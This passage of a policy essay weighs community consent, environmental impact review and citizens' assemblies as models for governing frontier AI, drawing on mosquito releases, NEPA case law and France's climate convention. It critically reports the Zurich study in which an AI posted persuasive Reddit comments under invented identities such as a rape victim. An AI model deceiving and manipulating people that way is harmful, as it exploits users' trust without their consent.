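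Both results were votes of a community, so whoever drew the community's boundary largely determined the answer. The county had a claim to decide because it would share the benefit if the method worked, and because disease can spread beyond a single suburb. Key Haven had a claim because the insects would fly into its houses. Its 643 votes were less than 2% of the county total, so its objection would have disappeared in a single county-wide count.

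Neither vote was binding. Scientific American's *Florida Keys Voters Split on Genetically Modified Mosquito Trial* explains that the decision fell to the mosquito control district's five-person board, which approved the contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*. Medical Xpress' *Florida Keys split on using genetically engineered mosquitoes to fight Zika* (2016) reports that the board's chairman, Phil Goodman, thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety, and that he expected a trial elsewhere in the county. Oxitec made its first releases in the Keys in 2021, at sites outside Key Haven and with a newer strain.

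The objectors therefore gained something from a non-binding vote. People at the later sites might fairly ask whether they had the same chance. A petition against the trial had collected more than 168,000 signatures, over twice the population of the Keys, so many signatories must have lived elsewhere. Those people could not vote in either ballot, though some may have feared lasting ecological effects beyond the islands.

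### Village leaders and a national government in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, made a far more thorough attempt to obtain a community's agreement. Its long-term aim is to reduce the number of malaria mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic element that offspring inherit more often than usual, so it spreads through a wild population. It started with sterile modified males without a gene drive. On 1 July 2019 the team released about 6,400 of them in Bana, a village in western Burkina Faso, along with about 8,500 unmodified siblings, to study how long they lived and how far they flew. The release was not expected to protect the villagers from malaria.

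*Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) describes how the village of Bana came to consent to the release. Project researchers first studied how the village made decisions, through 35 interviews and 15 group discussions. Together with residents, they drew up a list of who could speak for Bana, checked it with women, young people and ethnic minorities, and put it to a meeting of the whole village. Four people then signed on the village's behalf: the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council. They signed only after an audit of how well residents understood the plan.

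In a survey four months before the release, 143 of 148 respondents agreed to it, but fewer could explain it. Pare Toe and colleagues report that 56% could describe it as a release of males that would leave no offspring, although their own count, 76 of 126, works out at 60%. The rest knew that the mosquitoes were genetically modified. The survey is also weaker as a check on the leaders because interviewers sought out the head of each household, who in Bana is the oldest family member, and spoke to someone else only if the head was away. Auditors separately interviewed women, young people and minorities, who said they accepted the representatives, but two of the three auditors worked for Target Malaria.

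Moloo (2018) argued before the release that it was far from clear the project had the villages' "free, prior, and informed consent". The researchers replied, in effect, that residents put the group's decision above individual ones. That may well be true, and outsiders who insisted on individual vetoes would be overriding the village's own way of deciding. But giving the group's decision precedence also makes it harder to learn what a young woman in Bana would have said if the chief had not already agreed.

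The next release was in another village, Souroukoudingan, on 11 August 2025. Target Malaria (2025) says that it had permits from the national biosafety and environmental agencies, approval from an ethics committee and the agreement of the villages. The researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes, modified so that almost all their offspring would be male. A week later police raided the research institute and sealed its laboratories, and the government then sprayed Souroukoudingan with insecticide (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended all of Target Malaria's activities in the country. According to *Burkina* (Patinvoh, 2025), it gave no clear reason.

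*Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (APA News, 2025) notes that a coalition of Burkinabè civil society groups had strongly criticised the release, so the government may have been responding to real opposition outside the villages. Such opposition would have a basis, because a gene drive, if the project ever reached that stage, could spread far beyond any village that had agreed to it. But a military government ended the work, and ordinary Burkinabè had no vote on starting or stopping it.

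Thizy and colleagues report that the experts at their 2021 workshop could not agree how to define the community for such a release. If the insects spread far enough, the people affected may not share a culture, a government or even an interest in the outcome. The experts also wanted a community to be able to withdraw its agreement later. That is easy with sterile males, which soon die out, but it would accomplish very little once a gene drive is spreading. Withdrawing agreement would accomplish just as little once thousands of people have downloaded an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

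### People who are not research subjects

Bystander risk is the danger that research poses to people who are not its subjects. Ethics boards often leave it out because the American rules on human research require them to weigh the risks to subjects, meaning living people whom researchers treat, interact with or hold identifiable data about. The rules also direct boards to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study. A board may still ask about dangers to bystanders, but the rules do not direct it to do so.

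The philosopher Alec Walen defends treating research subjects and bystanders somewhat differently. Researchers normally need consent from their subjects because they use them to get results. They put bystanders at risk without using them, so Walen argues that bystanders' consent is more often unnecessary. At the workshop on gene drives, some participants objected that nobody directly receives a mosquito release, so the whole village would count as bystanders under this definition. The distinction also matters little to someone facing a serious danger, because a person who catches a virus that escaped from a laboratory is as ill as a volunteer who caught it in a trial.

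In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. An escaped virus could have infected people outside the laboratory, but the experiments had no human subjects, so an ethics board for human research had nothing to review. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated that ten American laboratories doing such work for ten years would have nearly a 20% chance of at least one accidental infection. Fouchier replied that his laboratory's precautions made an outbreak far less likely than his critics supposed. The American government paused funding for such experiments from 2014 to 2017, then introduced a special review in which experts weighed the danger to outsiders, who still had no say in whether to accept it.

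Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The AI posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, under invented identities that included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The forum's users did not know that AI had written the comments. In the researchers' draft findings, the comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, iAfrica reports, and the instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

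After the study, the researchers told the forum's moderators that disclosure would have made it unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). This argument resembles the fourth condition of the emergency rule, but nobody's life was in danger and the people on the forum received no treatment. Experimenting on them was also not the only option, since OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum without deceiving anyone on it.

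A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan. The university told 404 Media that the committee had warned the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were "not legally binding" (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). An American board reviewing an emergency trial could have refused to approve it. The researchers did not follow the committee's recommendations, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, and the team decided not to publish.

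The university maintained that the risks were minimal, which might be right for a single user who read one comment. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, pointed instead to the damage to the forum, which depends on its members believing they are arguing with other people. This harm also reached users who had never answered one of the AI's comments. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst holds that research participants provide a service and must know about the risks, even low ones.

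The moderators had worked with other researchers before and could have told the Zurich team what they would accept. Members do not elect moderators, so the moderators would have been imperfect representatives, and under the Ottawa Statement their permission could not have replaced the users' consent. Still, if the team had asked them, it would have learned of the objection before the experiment began.

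### What an AI developer could copy

A developer could start by identifying the people a particular decision puts at risk, as the emergency rule requires of researchers. It could list the affected wards and patients before a hospital trial. Before a general release, it could at least identify the groups most exposed to a known danger, such as hospitals running software that the model can break into, and consult people from those groups. Others should help draw up the list, because a developer working alone can leave out the people most likely to object.

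Disclosure is easier to apply to AI. The emergency rule requires it before and after a trial, and a developer could publish its plan and the expected risks before a large training run, then report what happened, including the tests the model failed. It would have to withhold some details that might help attackers. PolyHeme's bracelets are a reminder that publishing something on a website will not reach most of the people it concerns.

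A stopping rule in a medical trial specifies in advance which results will end or suspend the trial, and a monitoring committee outside the research team sees the data as they come in. A developer could release a model to a small number of customers and give such a committee the incident reports. Unlike OpenAI's Critical rating, a stopping rule would specify which finding ends the release. The rule works only while the developer can withdraw the model, so it suits a model that runs on the company's own computers much better than one that anyone can download.

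An independent board would need the power to refuse, which the Zurich committee lacked. It should also have to consider bystanders, since they are nearly everyone a frontier model endangers. Developers could also adopt the rule on reporting refusals, so that a board that rejected a dangerous experiment would tell the regulator and the boards of other companies planning something similar. The company would presumably pay for its board, as American hospitals and universities usually do, which is a reason to let someone else appoint the members.

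Village meetings, signatures from recognised leaders and local votes all depend on a bounded place or group. Cambridge, Massachusetts, could halt some DNA experiments in the 1970s because the laboratories were within the city's limits. A town could decide on a data centre in the same way, and a hospital's staff and patients could decide on a trial on their wards. No comparable body exists for the worldwide release of a model. A developer could survey people in many countries, as the World Mosquito Program surveys a city, but that would only measure opinion, and giving each person a veto would again make refusal almost certain. A single town consulted about a worldwide release would be in the position of Monroe County's voters, approving a risk that falls largely on other people.

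## Environmental review: publish the consequences before acting

Environmental review requires whoever plans an action to predict its effects, compare it with alternatives, publish the results, take comments and answer them. Nobody has to identify the people at risk in advance, because anyone who feels endangered can read the document and object. That matters for a model released worldwide, which has no single community that researchers could ask for permission.

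Objectors can insist that the agency answer them, but they have no veto, so a single neighbour cannot stop a power station. A court can enforce the duty to answer without deciding whether the project is wise. A judge who knows no nuclear physics can still tell whether an agency considered an alternative or ignored a serious comment.

Review also partly answers Hansson's complaint that patients accept or refuse a treatment somebody else has already designed, because an agency has to set out the alternatives while it can still choose one of them. Publication is also a check on bias, since it lets people who don't share the agency's interests weigh the risks and benefits for themselves. In the breeder reactor case, the D.C. Circuit noted that the Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to develop nuclear technology and might therefore play down the harm.

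### How an American review works

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has applied to "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Courts have read this to cover permits and funding for other people's projects as well as what the government builds itself.

Most actions get a light review. An agency can place routine work in a category that needs no detailed study. When it is unsure about the effects, it writes a short environmental assessment and stops there if it finds nothing significant. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the law, estimates in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) that about 99% of reviews take one of these shorter forms.

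An action with significant effects needs a full environmental impact statement, which traditionally goes through four stages.

1. The agency publishes a notice of intent, which describes the plan and invites suggestions.
2. It publishes a draft statement, and other agencies, companies and members of the public comment on it.
3. It publishes a final statement with its answers to the comments.
4. It issues a record of decision, which explains what it chose and why.

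According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*, an environmental impact statement must cover the project's reasonably foreseeable effects, a reasonable range of alternatives, and any resources the project would permanently commit. The duty to publish a draft and answer comments came largely from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew in 2025. Several agencies have since made the draft stage optional. These changes have weakened the public's opportunity to be heard.

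The European Union has required similar assessments since 1985. Its rules list the types of public and private project they cover, such as refineries and motorways. The authority that grants permission must take the public's comments into account and give reasons for its decision. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty with more than 40 member countries, adds rights to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. It calls for early participation, "when all options are open", and forbids discrimination by citizenship or residence. A foreigner who could not vote in an election can therefore still have a right to be heard. But both sets of rules were written for physical works and their pollution, and neither lists the training of an AI model.

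### The breeder reactor ruling

The plaintiff in the 1973 case was a group that explained scientific questions to the public. It could sue because the lack of an environmental statement made that work harder. The Atomic Energy Commission accepted that it had to write a statement for each large reactor, and it had already written one for a test facility and another for the first demonstration plant. But it resisted writing one for the breeder programme as a whole.

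Its reasons conflicted. It promised to discuss the wider programme in the statements on individual plants, but its own chairman, James Schlesinger, had testified that it would be a big mistake to burden one plant's review with such broad questions. It also argued that the programme was still too unformed for anyone to predict its effects without a crystal ball.

The trial judge had found it hard to say when the duty to prepare an impact statement began. Both sides agreed that nobody needed one for E = mc², and that the country would need one well before it had a thousand breeder plants.

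On appeal, Judge Wright answered that an agency could write an environmental impact statement too early or too late. In the first years of research the statement would be guesswork, and agencies should not model their statements on "the works of Jules Verne or H. G. Wells". Once the technology was commercially proven, the statement would be thorough and accurate but would have little influence, because the money would be spent and the other options gone. Wright proposed four questions to help decide when to write one.

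1. How likely is the technology to prove commercially feasible, and how soon?
2. How much meaningful information is there about its effects, and about the alternatives and their effects?
3. How far is the programme making irretrievable commitments and closing off options?
4. How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds?

Every answer favoured writing the statement at once. The government had committed itself to finishing a demonstration plant by 1980, and the Commission had a detailed schedule for doing so. The Commission had estimated the waste from a single plant and the number of plants through 2000, so it could calculate the total waste. It had also used a cost-benefit analysis running beyond 2000 to win money from Congress. Wright thought that if the Commission could forecast benefits that far ahead, it could forecast environmental harm too. Federal spending on the programme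 had passed $100 million a year, and the Commission admitted that this had slowed work on other reactor designs. The waste would be long-lived, so the environmental effects were clearly severe.

The part of the ruling that matters most for other technologies is its reason for not waiting until breeders were commercially proven. Development is expensive, and once it succeeds, the investment "acts to compel" the technology's use, so the decision to put people at risk is partly made during development. A country that has spent billions on one kind of reactor and little on its rivals will probably build that kind when it needs electricity, whatever an impact statement reveals.

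The court told agencies developing new technologies to reconsider regularly, perhaps every year, whether an environmental impact statement was due, and to give reasons if they thought it was not. It did not halt the programme, and the plaintiffs had not asked it to.

The Commission's forecasts turned out badly wrong. It had expected breeder reactors to match the country's 1973 generating capacity by 2000. Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant in 1983, after its estimated cost had risen several-fold, and the fleet was never built. A statement based on those forecasts would have described a large amount of waste that was never produced, but the public would still have learned from it what the Commission hoped to do.

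The Supreme Court later limited the legal force of Wright's questions in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a case about coal mining on the northern Great Plains. It held that the duty begins when an agency makes a proposal, and that judges cannot use such a balancing test to make it begin earlier. The four questions are still a sensible guide to when a review would be useful.

### The four questions applied to frontier AI

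Suppose an American developer plans a series of large training runs over the next two years, each meant to produce a more capable model than the last. Companies already sell frontier models, so commercial success is much closer than it was for breeder reactors, which were years from the market in 1973. If the programme aims at superintelligence, its success is harder to predict, and an honest impact statement would have to give a range of dates and explain why people disagree about them.

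The available information is fairly good on cyberattacks and much thinner on loss of control, while forecasts of job losses vary widely. Wright's reply to the crystal-ball argument applies well to job losses. A company that tells investors how much office work its models will take over could use that forecast to estimate the effect on office workers.

The comparison with reactors is weaker for dangerous capabilities. Engineers could calculate a breeder's waste from its design, whereas developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A statement written in January 2026 could easily have predicted that the break-ins at AISI's Zero Energy network were years away. It could at least have said that nobody knew, and Wright thought one function of a statement was to point out what is unknown.

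Some of the commitments resemble those in the breeder programme. Data centres and chips are expensive, so a developer that has bought them has a strong reason to use them. Once it has trained a model, it has the same reason to release it. Other commitments, such as publishing a model's weights, are even harder to reverse. Before training, the developer could choose a narrower model, or a slower schedule with more testing between runs. After training, its realistic choices are mostly about safeguards and the release date.

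The possible harms range in severity from a hospital losing its computers for a week to human extinction. Even someone who thinks extinction very unlikely would probably agree that the milder harms deserve a public forecast.

On Wright's approach, then, the developer should publish a statement before the next large run and revise it as test results come in. American law does not require this, because a private company can train a model without a federal licence, which leaves no federal action to review. A data centre may need federal permission, but the review then concerns the site. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports, for example, that an Interior Department appeals board suspended approval of the first data centre on federal land because officials had relied on a review of a solar plant.

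### What a review can leave out

Even where NEPA applies, an agency may cause harm as long as it has described that harm first. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a planned ski resort in a national forest in Washington state, the Supreme Court held that the law forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could lawfully decide that skiing was worth losing the entire local mule deer herd, provided it had properly studied the loss beforehand.

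An agency can also leave out harms it considers other people's responsibility. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), opponents of an 88-mile railway in Utah argued that its environmental review, though more than 3,600 pages long, had not properly covered the extra oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for the railway, holding that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer heavily to agencies on how far a review must go. An official approving a data centre could probably use the same reasoning to consider only its water, noise and power supply, and not what customers do with the models trained there.

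NEPA also covers only harm that follows from a change to the physical environment. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, local people argued that restarting the undamaged reactor would injure their mental health. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the regulator did not have to consider the anxiety of living with an imposed risk, because "a risk of an accident is not an effect on the physical environment". The regulator still had to consider what an accident would do. Agencies would presumably not have to consider job losses caused by software either, unless those losses followed from some physical change.

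### Remote catastrophes in court

In the early 1980s, scientists at the University of California altered a common bacterium so that it no longer helped frost form on leaves, and planned to spray it on a potato field. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the research, approved the experiment. Opponents feared the bacteria would spread. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit, in another opinion by Judge Wright, kept the experiment on hold because NIH had barely examined that risk, but lifted a wider ban on approving similar experiments. The scientists sprayed their field in 1987, after further review, and no known harm followed.

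The case is a fair model of how review can deal with an unlikely but serious danger. The judges only had to notice that the agency hadn't seriously considered the possibility of an ecological disaster, not estimate its probability. The delay had drawbacks, and the critics' worst fears proved unfounded, but NIH could not have known that from the analysis it had done.

The law helped Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho much less when they sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared it might create black holes or a strange form of matter that could consume the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. The judge in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* ruled without deciding who was right. The United States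 had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and did not control the machine, so there was no major federal action. CERN had sent the first beam round the collider about two weeks before the ruling. In 2010 an appeals court also found Wagner's fear too speculative to give him a right to sue.

CERN's physics was sound, so the court's decision did no harm. The court's reasoning is more worrying, because it would have been the same if the physics had been doubtful. A Hawaiian who believed the machine could kill him had no way to demand a review, because a foreign organisation ran it. Someone in Nairobi who fears an American AI model is in much the same position, and a fear shared with eight billion others is hard to present to a court as a concrete personal injury.

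Misuse raises another legal difficulty, because the direct cause of the harm is someone else's crime. In 2006, a federal appeals court in California held that the nuclear regulator had to consider a terrorist attack on a store of spent fuel. Three years later, an appeals court in Philadelphia refused to require this for a reactor in New Jersey, reasoning that an attacker's choice broke the causal link between the licence and the damage. If AI law followed the Philadelphia court, a review could omit cyberattacks, even though they are the best-measured danger.

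### Comments, delay and length

Comments sometimes change what an agency does. When the Department of Energy reviewed its nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in the late 1990s, comments on the draft led it to add a study of wildfires. The department then cleared trees and brush around places that held radioactive waste. In May 2000 a wildfire burned thousands of acres of the site. This is an encouraging precedent for AI laboratories, because outsiders pointed out a danger that insiders had underrated and the remedy was cheap.

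In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on about 30 federal regulations with the final texts. Agencies appeared to change their rules to suit business commenters but not other groups. This finding may not apply to impact statements, and businesses may have sent more useful technical comments. Still, other technology companies would probably have the most influence on an AI review that relied on written comments.

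Review may influence decisions as much by giving people time to act as through argument. In *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, a critical memo on the 2026 reform of NEPA, David Bookbinder (2026) observes that the process gives environmental groups time to organise. People who learn of a plan two years ahead can raise money, find experts and lobby politicians. This makes review more powerful than its formal rules suggest, and is also why developers resent it.

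The Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years from notice to final document, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Only 41% met the two-year limit that Congress set in 2023. Of the 1,903 statements completed between 2010 and 2024, 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* cites an official count in which the median final statement ran to 447 pages, while some early ones had fewer than ten. The centre names the risk of lawsuits as a key reason for the growth, since agencies that expect a challenge document more.

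The Center for Progressive Reform argues that review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. The official figures are partly consistent with this, because they include pauses that applicants, agencies or Congress may have caused. For AI, even the median review time would be far too long. At that pace, a review of OpenAI's models that began in September 2024 would have come out in November 2026, the month OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and the models it described would have been long out of date.

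One remedy is to publish a broad statement on the whole programme, as Wright ordered, and then shorter reviews of each step that build on it. Agencies call this tiering. The Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026) counted only 161 programme-wide or tiered reviews among 1,326 federal reviews for low-carbon technologies. It found that the tiered ones were faster, which suggests that tiering saves time.

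### The 2026 change in the law

On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls the biggest overhaul of federal project approvals in decades. The act bears directly on the case for review because it changes what a court can do when an agency breaks the rules.

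Until now, a judge could cancel a permit that rested on a defective review. Under the bill, as Bookbinder describes it, the judge may only send the review back for more work, and the project's approval "shall remain in effect" in the meantime. Agencies also need not consider research that appears after they announce a review. That would be a serious gap for AI, where the most important test result may be a month old. According to the *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment* by Democrats on two Senate committees, only people who took part in the comment period may sue, so those who discover the danger later cannot.

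Bookbinder predicts that agencies will put minimal effort into review, because the worst a court can do is order more paperwork. In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to the House, a group of law professors objected that the bill was lopsided. A developer could ask a judge to speed up a delayed permit, but neighbours who showed that the review had broken the law could not have the work halted, even temporarily.

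Supporters think this is overstated. A legal memorandum published with C2ES Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) concludes that NEPA will probably remain a meaningful part of the analysis agencies use to defend their permits. C2ES Action, a climate policy group, campaigned for the bill and commissioned the memorandum. The argument is reasonable for a pipeline or a power line, because courts can generally still overturn a permit under the other laws that govern it, which gives the agency a reason to analyze the consequences carefully. Frontier AI has no equivalent law, so if Congress only copied the new version of NEPA for AI training runs, a developer could publish a worthless statement and keep training.

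### Impact statements for AI

In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst suggested that police forces publish "algorithmic impact statements", explicitly modelled on NEPA, before buying software that predicts crime. Each statement would have to compare the available products and their likely discriminatory effects. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed a version for all public agencies, with public comment and access for outside researchers. Canada has since required federal departments to score their automated decision systems for risk and publish the results.

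These schemes cover governments' use of AI and mostly address unfair treatment of individuals. A separate bill in the U.S. Senate would order a study of AI's effects on energy and the environment, which again leaves out misuse and loss of control. California's 2025 law on frontier AI comes closer, because it requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new model. But it doesn't require them to compare alternatives or respond to public comments, and the deadline for publishing falls after the model has been trained.

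Before a large training run, the developer would publish a fuller statement. It would describe what the developer expected the model to be able to do, who might be harmed, what the developer did not know, and why a narrower model or a later start would not meet its needs. Anyone would have, say, 60 days to comment. The developer would have to reply to the substantial points, then publish a supplement if tests during training contradicted its forecast.

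Publishing a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities might help attackers or rivals. The US Navy faced a similar problem, and in 1981 the Supreme Court held that it did not have to disclose whether it had reviewed the effects of storing nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii, because the presence of such weapons was classified. AI developers could give sensitive findings to a government inspector and publish the rest. They might label anything embarrassing as sensitive, so the inspector should decide what stays secret.

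Selbst himself later warned that companies may turn impact assessment into a box-ticking exercise. They hold most of the information and write the document, and their lawyers will favour wording that admits as little as possible. This seems likely if only the developer's staff work on the statement. Box-ticking would be harder if independent testers wrote the chapter on dangerous capabilities and the developer had to publish it unedited.

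A mandatory waiting period would also slow American companies while foreign rivals carried on. Sixty days is short compared with the 26 months a typical federal review takes, and a developer could use the time to prepare its data and computers. Lawsuits would cause longer delays if every unanswered comment could hold up a training run for a year. Congress could limit those delays by giving challengers a short deadline to sue and sending cases straight to an appeals court, as the 2026 bill does for NEPA. It could still let the court suspend training until the developer supplied a missing analysis.

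## Citizens' assemblies: let a random sample of the public decide

Anyone can comment on an environmental impact statement, but most people never do. Most comments come from people who already have a strong opinion, have money at stake or have time to read several hundred pages. The organisers of a citizens' assembly try to hear from everyone else, so they choose members by lot and usually pay them for the weeks or months of work.

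### How an assembly works

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met from October 2019 to June 2020, is a useful example because thirty social scientists watched it from the inside. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked.

1. The organisers generated 300,000 telephone numbers at random, reached 11,400 people and asked whether they would take part.
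2. From those who were willing, they picked 190 to match the French population in age, sex, education, region, type of job, and whether people lived in a town or the countryside.
3. The members heard an introduction from climate scientists and then questioned other experts.
4. They worked in five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Professional facilitators led the discussions. Between sessions, technical advisers assessed the members' ideas and lawyers redrafted them as legal text.
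5. All the members voted on the proposals, with a simple majority deciding.
6. They delivered a 460-page report to the government.

Amandine Roggeman, a 27-year-old from Paris, told DW that she first thought her text-message invitation was a joke. Members got €84 a day, plus help with child care and lost income. The organisers recognised 159 people as members, and about two-thirds of them attended every session. The assembly cost €6.7 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), the French budget was nearly ten times that of Britain's climate assembly, which had the more modest job of informing Parliament.

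### What an assembly adds to a poll

Pollsters can question far more people than citizens' assemblies can include, for far less money. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five differently worded national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls show that a majority is uneasy, but not how much medical progress people would give up for a slower pace, or what they would do if China refused to slow down. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, similarly argues that polls give only broad indicators of how the public might judge competing proposals.

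Advocates of assemblies argue that a poll records what people think now, when most have had little reason to study the subject. An assembly is meant to estimate what the same people would think after hearing the evidence and defending their views to others who disagreed. Because the members come from the general public and have no office to protect, other people can treat their conclusion like advice from a sensible neighbour who has looked into the subject.

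The French convention offers some support for this idea. The climate scientist Valérie Masson-Delmotte spoke at the start, and many members later said publicly that her talk had radically changed their attitude to climate change, an effect a poll could not have had.

The members' change of mind on the carbon tax is harder to interpret. At the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a questionnaire favoured raising it. At the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion between economists, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failures, and the convention never returned to the subject. By the end, 57% of those voting wanted a five-year moratorium before anyone discussed an increase. Because the members had cut the evidence short, it is doubtful that their final view was better informed.

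### Ireland

Assemblies have had their clearest effect in Ireland. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and voters approved it two years later by 62% to 38%. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, a question politicians had avoided for years, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. Giraudet and colleagues count three referendums that followed Irish assemblies, and voters backed the assembly's recommendation in two of them.

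In March 2024, however, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments, on the family and on care, that came out of a later assembly. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so it is hard to know whether the members or the ministers had misjudged the public.

Ireland's success owes a lot to its constitution, which only a referendum can change. The government could have ignored the assembly's recommendations on abortion, but it could not have legalised abortion on those terms without asking the voters. In most countries, rules for AI companies would be ordinary legislation, so a parliament could adopt, rewrite or ignore an assembly's proposals without a public vote.

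### France and the promise of no filter

In November 2018 a planned rise in the carbon tax helped set off the Yellow Vests protests against policies that many people thought unfair to the poor. President Macron created the climate convention partly in response. Its task was to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised that the members' proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. In return, the members had to write proposals precise enough to enact.

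They approved 149 and rejected one, a cut in the working week from 35 hours to 28. A week later Macron accepted 146 and vetoed three: a 4% tax on company dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

The members could also have asked for a referendum on their technical proposals, as prominent organisers encouraged them to, but between 60% and 80% voted against it. Some said that other voters would not be as well informed as they were. This was an awkward argument for them to make, because their authority rested on resembling those voters. The philosopher Cristina Lafont had already criticised assemblies as shortcuts around the wider public. Other members expected the country to vote for or against Macron instead of on the proposals, and many dreaded having to campaign. They did request referendums on constitutional changes, but Macron took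 up only one and could not get the parliamentary agreement he needed for it.

Whether Macron broke the promise depends partly on what it meant. Berghmans (2024) calls the mandate ambiguous and suggests that some filtering was arguably right. A president can submit a proposal to parliament unchanged but cannot make parliament pass it, and the National Assembly received more than 7,000 amendments to the climate bill. But Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, reports that many proposals disappeared or shrank earlier, in negotiations between ministers, lobbyists and the convention's members. Those earlier changes are much harder to reconcile with "without filter", because the government controlled what went into its own bill.

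In February 2021 the members met again and gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of them gave zeros on many measures regardless of what the advisers had told them about each one, so the average probably makes the others look more dissatisfied than they were. The members gave an average of 7.6 when asked how far citizens' assemblies could improve democratic life.

### Why the counts disagree

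Estimates of how many of the 149 proposals survived differ widely. In *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, written for the consultancy Carbone 4, Foulon and Delage found that the government's bill included 18 unchanged and left out 26 entirely. Courant found that the government had rejected more than half. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), a later briefing from the London School of Economics and a network on climate assemblies, is the most favourable to the government.

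| Count | What it covered | Unchanged | Modified | Dropped |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Foulon and Delage | The bill of May 2021, before the Senate considered it | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Courant | The bill and executive measures, as of June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | Longer-term policy, as of 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Foulon and Delage's middle figure, and the last figure for Averchenkova and colleagues, are simply what remains after subtracting the others.

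The first two counts describe almost the same moment, so time cannot explain why one has three times as many rejections as the other. Courant looked at executive measures as well as the bill, which should have lowered the number of rejections. Most likely the counts rest on different judgments about when a weakened proposal stops being the same proposal. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours. The bill banned them only where the train took less than two and a half, which according to Foulon and Delage affected five routes that were losing Air France money anyway. They call this partial adoption, but a stricter judge could fairly call it a rejection.

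Time probably matters more for the third count. Averchenkova and colleagues could include four more years of laws, decrees and budgets, so a proposal missing from the 2021 bill might have become policy by the time they looked. Some of those policies might have happened without the convention. But the briefing finds that several of the recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before the members took them up.

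Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured incentives over regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. The Ecologic Institute's *Lessons learned from Citizens Assemblies in Member States* (2021) had also concluded from France that concrete recommendations have more influence. Foulon and Delage's comparison shows that tougher ideas were weakened or dropped: a ban on advertising the most polluting products became a ban on advertising fossil fuels, and a ban on building or expanding airports was dropped. The government itself estimated that the bill's measures would deliver between half and two-thirds of the emissions target.

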